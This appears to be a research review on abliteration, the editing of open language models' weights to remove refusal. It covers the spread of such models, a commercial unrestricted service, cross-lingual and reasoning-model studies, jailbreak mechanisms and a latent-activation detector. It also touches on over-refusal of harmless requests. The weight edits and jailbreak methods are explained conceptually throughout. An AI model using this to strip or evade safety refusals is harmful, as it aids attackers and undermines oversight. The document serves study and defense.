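Most people now call the technique abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". The term covers a family of weight edits that remove refusal without fine-tuning. The simplest of these edits orthogonalizes the weights against one difference-in-means direction.

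Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures come from WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. Abliterated models there outnumber those that lost their safeguards in other ways, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports.

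There are more listings than distinct edits because people often upload the same edited model several times in different compressed formats. The listings also don't measure how many people use the models or for what. Still, repeat uploads alone can't easily explain a tenfold increase in about two years.

Automation is probably a large part of the reason. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to take a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. He must mean small models, because a laptop at that price can't hold a large one.

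Evidence about how people use abliterated models is anecdotal, because the models run on users' own computers, where developers can't see the requests. WXXI News reports that several people on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models, and that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. It also reports that a user on a cybercrime forum recommended an abliteration tool to another who wanted to make scam calls. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, worries less about the information these models provide than about their tone. Some respond to a plan for violence with cheerful encouragement, which he fears could push an isolated person further.

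Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, has published one of the few measurements of how abliterated models behave. His team sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models, including two abliterated ones that anyone could download. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, while 57% of all replies in the test were refusals. Two models are a small sample, and a model can comply without giving useful help. Hadley argues that tests should score a model's willingness to answer separately from how much its answers add to what a search engine would find.

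### A commercial service

The largest open models need far more computing power than individuals own. Tom's Hardware, reporting on Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, noted that abliterated models were already common and that running one of this size takes an enormous amount of hardware (*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). In July 2026 Hadley called the hardware requirement "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property" and expected it to disappear once someone offered an edited frontier model as a hosted service from a permissive jurisdiction.

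At the end of August, a startup in Palo Alto, California, also called Abliteration, released an edited version of GLM-5.3, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company says it used orthogonalization and changed nothing else in the model. Customers use it through a browser or from their own programs, so they don't need the hardware or skill to edit a model. In October the company added a cheaper model based on one from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, as Wright (2026) reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*.

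TechCrunch tested the service for a report published on September 3. According to Wright's summary, the model agreed to write code for stealing saved browser passwords and to help with cultivating a dangerous pathogen. A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Customers can also add their own moderation layer, but the company has no robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a brief based on the TechCrunch report.

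The company mainly argues that defenders need such a model. To test a system against attack, a security team has to reproduce what an attacker would do, and ordinary models often refuse to help. A co-founder identified as Devon said the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible". The company also appeals to developers annoyed by over-refusal.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a free tool that automates abliteration, makes a more political case. He told NPR that AI models are tools for retrieving information, much like search engines, and that a very small number of companies now decide what is acceptable. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

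Critics think the likely harm from abliterated models outweighs the benefits. In a TechCrunch interview, AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compared the models to sociopaths and predicted that people will use them to do harm. The investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen expects a gray market of companies selling jailbroken versions of other developers' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that American companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

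Defenders do use these models, but their needs don't justify everything the company offers. Some security firms told TechCrunch that they find the models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. If the customers are mainly defenders, checking who they are would lose the company little business and address much of the criticism. Over-refusal is also a legitimate complaint, but a model can refuse fewer harmless requests without complying with nearly all harmful ones. Weidmann's argument about who should set the limits is harder to answer, because any identity check or license puts someone in charge of that decision. His argument applies better to models people run themselves than to a hosted service, where the company still sets the limits.

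### Rules and proposals

According to Gizmodo, no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, so a company that removes them does not violate any such requirement. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most advanced models. The framework exempts open models, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

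In April 2026 NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in a closed briefing. Researchers asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting. Committee members said the briefing made regulation seem more urgent, as A News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). The demonstration showed that the abliterated model would comply, but not whether its plan would work.

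MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes two bills that came before Congress in the autumn. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers of covered models to let the National Security Agency examine those models before release, and again before deployment after "substantial modifications". The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices. Both bills were in committee as of mid-November.

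The second bill would not affect a private service that runs an edited Chinese model for private customers. The first might, depending on whether the law treats someone who edits another company's model as a developer and whether a rank-one change, which is mathematically small but greatly alters the model's behavior, counts as substantial. Neither bill would do much to stop individuals from editing models at home.

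Hadley also wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before publishing the weights, and to disclose the result. He knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. If removal succeeds and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release or no release may be appropriate. He also wants companies that run models for others to check customers who use edited models at scale. He doesn't oppose open weights, which he values for privacy, cost and national control. He would prefer a technical solution that makes refusal hard to remove.

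Sites such as Hugging Face could also limit access to models that people trained specifically for harmful purposes. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment commissioned by the British government, discusses this option and warns that once weights are public, it can be difficult to tell legitimate from malicious uses. Removing listings would make edited models harder to find, but it wouldn't affect copies that people already have. Weidmann told NPR he is working to keep his tool available if hosting sites take abliterated models down.

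## How far the finding repeats across models, languages and reasoning

The original study tested 13 models on English prompts, which they answered without writing out any reasoning first. Later studies have found a direction that affects refusal in most of the open models they examined, and a direction found in one language often works in others. The amount of refusal that remains after removing the direction varies greatly.

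### Fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated Arditi and colleagues' prompts into 13 other languages. They tested each language with 572 harmful prompts, translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard to judge whether the model had complied. The table gives three unmodified models' compliance rates (in percent) for half of the languages.

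| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The team then extracted a refusal direction from English prompts and ablated it while the models answered in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language for models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of the requests, the rate rose to 87%.

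Directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well as the English one. This suggests that the transfer isn't specific to English, even though models trained mostly on English seem to process other languages partly through it. Ablating any one of these three directions pushed compliance to around 90% or higher in nearly every language. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception, and Gemma 2 9B still complied with 28% of the requests when the English direction was added.

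According to Wang and colleagues, the direction transfers because the difference-in-means vectors of different languages are nearly parallel, so erasing one mostly erases the others. They argue that the models comply more often outside English because harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated there. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups of points are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Chinese and Thai.

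But separation can't be the whole explanation. Yoruba scored better than German in the same model, at 0.32, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

The title limits the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model reliably refuses. The team applies this label loosely, counting Thai even though Qwen2.5 7B's compliance rate in Thai is 21%. Yoruba is the only one of the 14 languages with very little training data and few language tools, so the study provides little evidence about such languages in general.

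### Languages with little training data

Safety training often carries over poorly to these languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested whether the refusal direction carries over, repeating the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5 14B, with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The first row of the table gives the model's compliance in percent before any change. The other rows give it after ablating a direction extracted from the language on the left.

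| Direction from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The columns are hard to compare directly, because the model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the possible increase each ablation achieved. With $c_0$ for the compliance rate before ablation and $c_1$ for the rate after it, this is

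$$\Delta = \frac{c_1 - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

Removing the English direction raised Tajik compliance by 7.1 of a possible 8.0 percentage points, so $\Delta$ is 0.89. For Bashkir, $\Delta$ is 0.81. The model's few refusals in these languages therefore depended largely on the same direction as its English refusals.

Directions extracted from Bashkir and Tajik did much worse. The Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik, and ablating the Bashkir direction made the model comply less often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik, since the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, or 63% of the possible increase.

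The extraction method may be partly responsible. Ivanova followed the procedure of Wang and colleagues, which discards harmful prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse and then computes the average from the rest. If the model complies with 92% of requests in a language, few prompts may remain. Translation quality is also uncertain, because Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

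The experiment also weakens the geometric explanation. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one where the two were extracted (cosine similarity of about −0.01), but ablating the English direction still removed most of the remaining refusals in Bashkir. Two languages can therefore have very different difference-in-means vectors even when one direction controls refusal in both.

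This matters for interpreting Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, who studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed a harmful-minus-harmless difference $r_\ell$ for each language and measured how far it extends along the English difference $r_{en}$:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} \times 100\%$$

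The retained component would be 100% for a language that produced as strong a signal along this direction as English. For literal translations in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, it was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the prompts to suit the local culture hardly changed that figure, so lost cultural nuance in translation doesn't seem to be the main problem.

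Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal representation of harm. But they measured only activations. They didn't record whether the models refused, and they didn't ablate anything. Harmful prompts in these languages barely activate the English direction, which can explain why models so rarely refuse them. This doesn't show that the direction would have no effect in these languages.

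Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) reach a similar explanation in *Minionese* after testing 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by amount of training data. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters plain translations of 385 harmful prompts, along with three altered versions. In the two upper tiers, the models mostly refused in at least 75% of the combinations of language and version. In the third tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, that share fell to 31% for two models and 50% for the other.

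Refusals dropped before classifiers became comparably worse at using the activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the upper three tiers, simple linear classifiers still separated the two well, with an area under the curve of at least 0.85 (0.5 is chance). Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models often represent a request as harmful without enough activity along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In some of the lowest-tier languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers performed close to chance in late layers, so the information about harm may be missing too. This evidence is correlational, so it is weaker than evidence from an intervention.

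If a model fails to refuse because its refusal direction is too weakly active, adding the direction should restore refusals. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested this by raising the component along an English refusal direction to a minimum level whenever it was lower. In Mistral 7B, this increased refusals of harmful requests in Igala, a Nigerian language, by 75 percentage points, while the model refused 6% of harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, refusals of harmful requests rose by 81 points, but the model also refused every harmless request.

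Faruna also reports that the method reduced refusals in Arabic, by 20 points in Llama 3.1 70B. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues, who found that English directions transferred to 14 languages, including Arabic. The preprint is weak evidence against their finding. Faruna describes the Arabic failure as universal, but an appendix lists a 21-point increase for Llama 3 8B. For the same model, Faruna gives a starting refusal rate of 30% in Igbo and an increase of 80 points, which add up to more than 100% unless the starting rate differed between runs. Many apparent refusals from the smaller models were actually statements of uncertainty about the language.

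### Models that reason before answering

In an ordinary chat model, refusal largely depends on the activations just before the first word of the reply. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before its final answer, so its refusal could depend on the prompt, the chain of thought, or both.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied this in four open models. Three of them, Qwen3 8B and two small DeepSeek-R1 models built on Llama and Qwen, learned to reason by distillation, which means training on text that a larger model has written. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about written safety policies.

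The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they had the model write five chains of thought, then sampled five answers from each chain. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific compliance.

Suppose that all the answers following one chain score 0 and all those following another score 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 across the answers to the prompt but 0 within each chain, so the choice of chain explains all the variation. If the chain made no difference, the two standard deviations would be about the same.

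In all four models, fixing the chain of thought made the outcome much less variable for many prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the result was practically certain once the reasoning was complete. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects refusal, but it doesn't show that the reasoning determines the outcome in every case. Some prompts produced a refusal every time, which could be because the prompt alone determines the outcome or because the model's reasoning always reaches the same conclusion.

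The team tested where in the reasoning the outcome becomes fixed, using only prompts for which different chains led to different results. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model continue from each cut ten times. In the DeepSeek model based on Llama, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the DeepSeek model based on Qwen, perhaps because both models had learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

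Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may learn to produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't function as it. The comparison can't confirm this, since the models also differ in size and safety training. It covers 32 prompts per model, chosen because the reasoning mattered for them, so we can't use it to estimate how often a single sentence decides the outcome.

The team also extracted refusal directions from these models, once from the tokens at the end of the prompt and once from the chain of thought. Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four, so the refusal direction exists in reasoning models in some form. But ablation was less reliable than in ordinary chat models and did more damage, typically lowering performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

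Some of the difference from the 2024 results could come from the method. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless prompts, while this team compared prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. The scoring also makes ablation look less effective, because StrongREJECT requires more than the absence of a refusal and the researchers counted unfinished answers as 0.

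### Questions that require a letter

Refusal can also disappear when only the format of a question changes. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with open-ended versions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused some of the open-ended versions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. They also chose the correct letter about as often for questions they refused in open-ended form as for questions they answered.

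Llama's activations showed a matching drop along the refusal direction. For questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in that form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. An adversarial suffix also lowers the activation along the direction to about the harmless level. Qwen's similarity was only slightly lower in multiple-choice form, and that comparison used only 67 refused questions.

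The main cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter, not the answer options themselves. When Llama was given the options without this instruction, the probability of the token that usually opens its refusals was about 0.5. Adding the instruction anywhere in the prompt lowered it to about 0.05. An instruction that allows only four letters as replies would lower this probability even if nothing about refusal had changed, so the activations are better evidence that something did.

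The team also found some causal evidence that selecting an answer letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65. The probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, though most of the lost probability didn't go to refusal. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. In Qwen, disabling the corresponding heads did not bring refusal back.

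The result means that a harmful subject alone isn't enough to activate the refusal direction. It also means that a multiple-choice score in safety testing measures what a model knows but is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse to explain it.

### The choice of harmless prompts

Every refusal direction comes from comparing two sets of requests. In most studies, one set is harmful and the other covers everyday subjects such as cooking, travel or grammar, so the sets differ in subject as well as in harm. Matching the subjects, for example by comparing requests for hacking help to questions about network defense, should cancel out the subject and leave a purer refusal signal.

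Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tested this on Qwen 3.5 2B with 481 harmful prompts in nine categories. On a ten-prompt test, directions from the usual unmatched comparison could eliminate all ten refusals, while those from the topic-matched comparison never eliminated more than one.

The activations can be written as sums to show what each comparison measures. Let $b$ be the average activation on everyday requests, $t$ the change that comes with a dangerous subject, and $s$ the further change when the request is actually harmful. The two differences are then

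$$\text{unmatched: } (b + t + s) - b = t + s$$

$$\text{matched: } (b + t + s) - (b + t) = s$$

Petrov found that the matched difference was about a tenth as long as the unmatched one. He argues that $s$ is the true refusal component but is too small for its removal to have a noticeable effect, and that $t$ is a harmless extra component that makes the unmatched vector large enough to work.

This explanation is incomplete, because if the model refused only because of $s$, removing $s$ should stop the refusals however small $s$ is. Noise may have made the matched direction a poor estimate, since it distorts a short difference more than a long one. But by Petrov's measure, the matched direction captured 60% of the difference between refused and answered prompts on the same subject, compared with 69% for the unmatched direction, so noise alone is a less convincing explanation.

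Alternatively, refusal may depend partly on $t$, with the model responding to a dangerous subject as well as to harmful intent. This would help explain over-refusal. The usual difference-in-means would then measure a mixture of the two, and that mixture would control refusal. The test used ten prompts on one small model, most of whose layers use a different kind of attention from a standard transformer, so it can't establish whether this explanation is right. It does show that a failure to find a working direction may come from the choice of prompts.

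### Newer releases

Refusal might be harder to remove from recent models if developers' safety training is improving. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared an older and a newer release in each of five model pairs, two from Qwen and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. Young used WildGuard to measure how often the edited models still refused 972 harmful prompts that were not used to make the edits.

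Across model families, the newer model's refusal rate after direction-based removal ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. Only OLMo's increase was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Gemma's increase came from a collection of requests for malicious code, and on the public prompt sets the newer Gemma model refused less than the older one. A test on a single model family or prompt set could therefore have suggested either that newer models retain more refusal or that they don't.

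Direction-based removal can also fail. After one such edit, Gemma 4 31B refused more often than before. Newer models may implement refusal differently because of changes in their training, or their later layers may compensate for the edit, but Young measured neither. The results also provide little evidence about how well a model would resist removal if its developer had trained it to do so.

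## Judging a request harmful and refusing it are represented separately

Researchers find the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Chat models refuse almost all of the harmful requests and answer almost all of the harmless ones, so the two sets differ in two respects at once. Let $b$ be the average activation on a harmless request that the model answers, $h$ the change that comes with representing a request as harmful, and $f$ the change that comes with preparing to refuse. If these changes simply add up, the difference-in-means is

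$$(b + h + f) - b = h + f$$

and nothing in it shows how much is $h$ and how much is $f$. Ablating or adding the direction doesn't settle the matter, because a change in either part could change how often the model refuses.

Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. The activation should be near $b + h$ in the first case and near $b + f$ in the second. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. The activation for this request should be close to those for other harmless requests if it tracks harm, and close to those for requests for help with crimes if it tracks refusal.

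Zhao and colleagues used such exceptions to argue that models represent harm along a separate direction, the harmfulness direction. There were earlier hints of this in two other papers from 2025, *AdaSteer* and *SafeSwitch*, which found that activations on harmful and harmless requests can differ even when the model answers both. But many researchers assumed that the refusal direction was the model's representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues cite *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) as an example.

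### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

Models refuse less often without the post-instruction tokens, the template tokens that follow the request, even though the activation at the request's last word can already draw on the entire request. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspected that the model represents the request's harmfulness by the last word and forms most of its refusal signal at the post-instruction tokens.

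They sorted requests into four groups, according to whether each was harmful and whether the model refused it. Then they averaged the activations of the two ordinary groups to get two centers, $\mu_R$ for refused harmful requests and $\mu_A$ for answered harmless ones. They scored any other activation $x$ by comparing its cosine similarity to each center:

$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_R) - \cos(x, \mu_A)$$

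For example, if the centers are $(0, 5)$ and $(5, 0)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ has cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 with them. Its score is the difference, 0.2, so it is closer to the refused harmful requests. The team calculated this score at every layer, at the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

| Requests | At the last request token, closer to | At the last template token, closer to |
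|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The same requests therefore group mostly by harm at the last request token and by refusal at the other position. This held on average in all three models studied: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. In Llama 2, the strong refusal signal appeared only in later layers. The team also tested the tokens in between and two before the end of the request. Only the last request token sorted both kinds of exception by harm in every model.

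The clusters could partly reflect phrasing, because the last request token is a word or punctuation mark from the request itself, while the last template token is the same for every prompt. AdvBench consists of commands and XSTest largely of questions. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, and so did some of the answered requests that the team used as harmless examples. Similar wording might therefore have brought these two groups closer together, which makes an intervention a better test than clustering.

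### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction as the difference-in-means at the last request token, and the refusal direction as the difference-in-means at the last template token. Adding either direction could make models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2. These results don't show what either direction represents, because both push the model toward refusal.

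The team therefore designed a task in which a harm signal and a refusal signal should produce opposite answers. They take a harmless request, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and add a question after it asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without intervention, the model correctly answers "No".

"No" also expresses refusal, and "Certainly" often begins a compliant reply. Adding a vector to the activations should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly" if the vector makes the model represent the request as more harmful, but the answer should stay "No" if the vector only makes the model more inclined to refuse.

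In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", as expected if it controls words of refusal and acceptance.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse on harmful requests, where the correct answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. They found the same pattern with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3.

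This is causal evidence, which the cluster analysis couldn't provide. If both vectors were imperfect measurements of the same internal quantity, adding either one should have moved the answer in the same direction.

A weakness of the experiment is that the team added the two vectors at different tokens. It added the harmfulness direction only to the request, which comes before the question. It added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because that direction had almost no effect when added only to the request. That failed attempt is informative because it compares both vectors at the same place, and only the harmfulness direction changes the answer. Still, the refusal direction comes from the template tokens, and the model may not use such a vector when it appears earlier in the prompt.

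It is unclear whether the effect is specific to the harmfulness direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5 14B and 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which used a random vector of equal length as a control, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

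The harmfulness direction is also less of a single thing than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues extracted both from separate categories of harm in Qwen2. The refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories, but the corresponding figure for harmfulness was only 0.6. They then ran the reply-inversion test on harmful requests from that category, subtracting various harmfulness directions:

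| Category the harmfulness direction came from | Answers of "No" (%) |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100 |
| Adult content | 100 |
| Political campaigning | 32 |
| Average of all categories | 52 |

A model may therefore represent several kinds of harm in different ways and still refuse them all in much the same way.

### What jailbreaks change

Zhao and colleagues averaged $s$ across layers at each position to give every prompt a harmfulness score and a refusal score. Comparing the two can show whether a jailbreak hides the harm in a request or only prevents the refusal. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewrites of a request sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well.

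This could resolve the apparent conflict between the earlier suffix results on Qwen 1.8B and Vicuna.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied three other types of jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B, using only prompts that had succeeded. Prompts that give the model a persona lowered activity along the refusal direction but not along the harmfulness direction. Prompts that disguise the request as a programming task lowered both. An automated method that rewrites the request lowered activity along the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active.

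In Qwen2.5 7B, the persona prompts and the rewritten requests produced moderate to high activity along both the harmfulness and refusal directions, but the model complied. This fits poorly with the idea that activity along the refusal direction is enough to cause a refusal. Perhaps the refusal signal was too weak to trigger a refusal, or something else in the prompt overrode it.

Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Signs of harm returned there, strongly for the persona prompts and the rewrites and moderately for the disguised code. The paper concludes that the model "knows what it is producing". A simpler explanation is that the harmful text is by then in the model's context in plain form, so the activations resemble those for other harmful text. Under either explanation, a monitor that missed the harm in the prompt might catch it in the reply.

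Restoring the harm signal during an attack doesn't reliably restore refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply. It reports that adding a harmfulness direction restored more refusal than adding a random vector did, but found no setting that restored refusal selectively.

### What fine-tuning changes

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The models began to comply with harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but their harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. Fine-tuning of this kind seems to alter what the model does about harm much more than whether it represents it. (How deep this makes safety training is a separate question.)

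The team also examined the fine-tuned models' activations at the last template token, subtracting the average on harmless requests from the average on harmful requests that the models now answered. Because the models answered both sets, the difference should be $h$, with no $f$, in the notation above. Yet adding it to the activations on harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, though the rates fell slightly with more fine-tuning.

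Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the refusal direction surviving fine-tuning. If so, a model that no longer refuses can still contain a refusal signal. Alternatively, the last template token may also carry information about harm, and adding more of that information may lead to refusal. *Minionese* provides some evidence for this. Ifebi and colleagues detected harm in languages where refusal often failed, using classifiers on activations from the last template token rather than the end of the request. A strict division between harm at one position and refusal at the other is therefore too simple.

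### Latent Guard

If a model represents a request as harmful even when it fails to refuse, developers could use that representation to screen requests. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It flags a request if its harmfulness score is positive. The score comes from activations the chat model already computes, so Latent Guard needs no second model.

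They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a later version of Meta's safety classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three test columns contain jailbreak prompts that worked on that row's model, and the last two contain the model's other mistakes. Llama Guard's scores vary by row because each model has its own set of failures.

| Model | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Refused harmless | Answered harmful |
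|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

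Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons, with a large advantage on persuasion. It also correctly passed most of the harmless requests that the chat models had refused, so it might help reduce over-refusal. But its examples came from some of the same collections as the test prompts, which probably raised its accuracy.

Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% of the unsafe messages and passed 92.6% of the safe ones. Latent Guard with Qwen2 caught 34.0% and passed 80.1%. With Llama 2, it caught 72.7% but passed only 35.3% of the safe messages.

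Its results on the unsafe categories of an OpenAI moderation dataset were also uneven. With Qwen2, it detected 21.5% of the sexual content, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. Adding a small number of examples from the category, such as 50, raised this to 94.1%. The Llama 2 version detected 82.3% without extra examples, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to that model's more unified representation of harm. But the ToxicChat result suggests that this version may have scored higher because it flags most messages, whether safe or unsafe.

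*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests written in code, explains why a reliable detector of the harm representation would be valuable. If encoding a request leaves that representation intact, developers should fix how the model uses it. If encoding degrades the representation, the model needs more or better safety data. Refusal rates are the same in both cases, so they can't show which fix is needed. The study tried to distinguish the two cases with a classifier trained on other prompts, but withdrew the attempt and lists it as a defect rather than a finding.

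### Whether the difference is only one of position

Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens. In Llama 2, the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which the team cites as a sign that they are distinct. But activations at different tokens might point in different directions even if they carry the same information.

Reblitz-Richardson shows that this concern is serious. In four newer models, activations at the template token just before the reply vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 for activations within the text in the three that aren't reasoning models. A direction from the text therefore tends to be nearly perpendicular to one from the template token, whatever the two represent.

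In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness direction from the end of the request had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later position. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions from the end of the request, the similarity was 0.977. The low similarity across positions is therefore weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. The high similarity doesn't prove that the model has only one representation, because the two directions came from largely the same contrast between prompts and so had to be similar.

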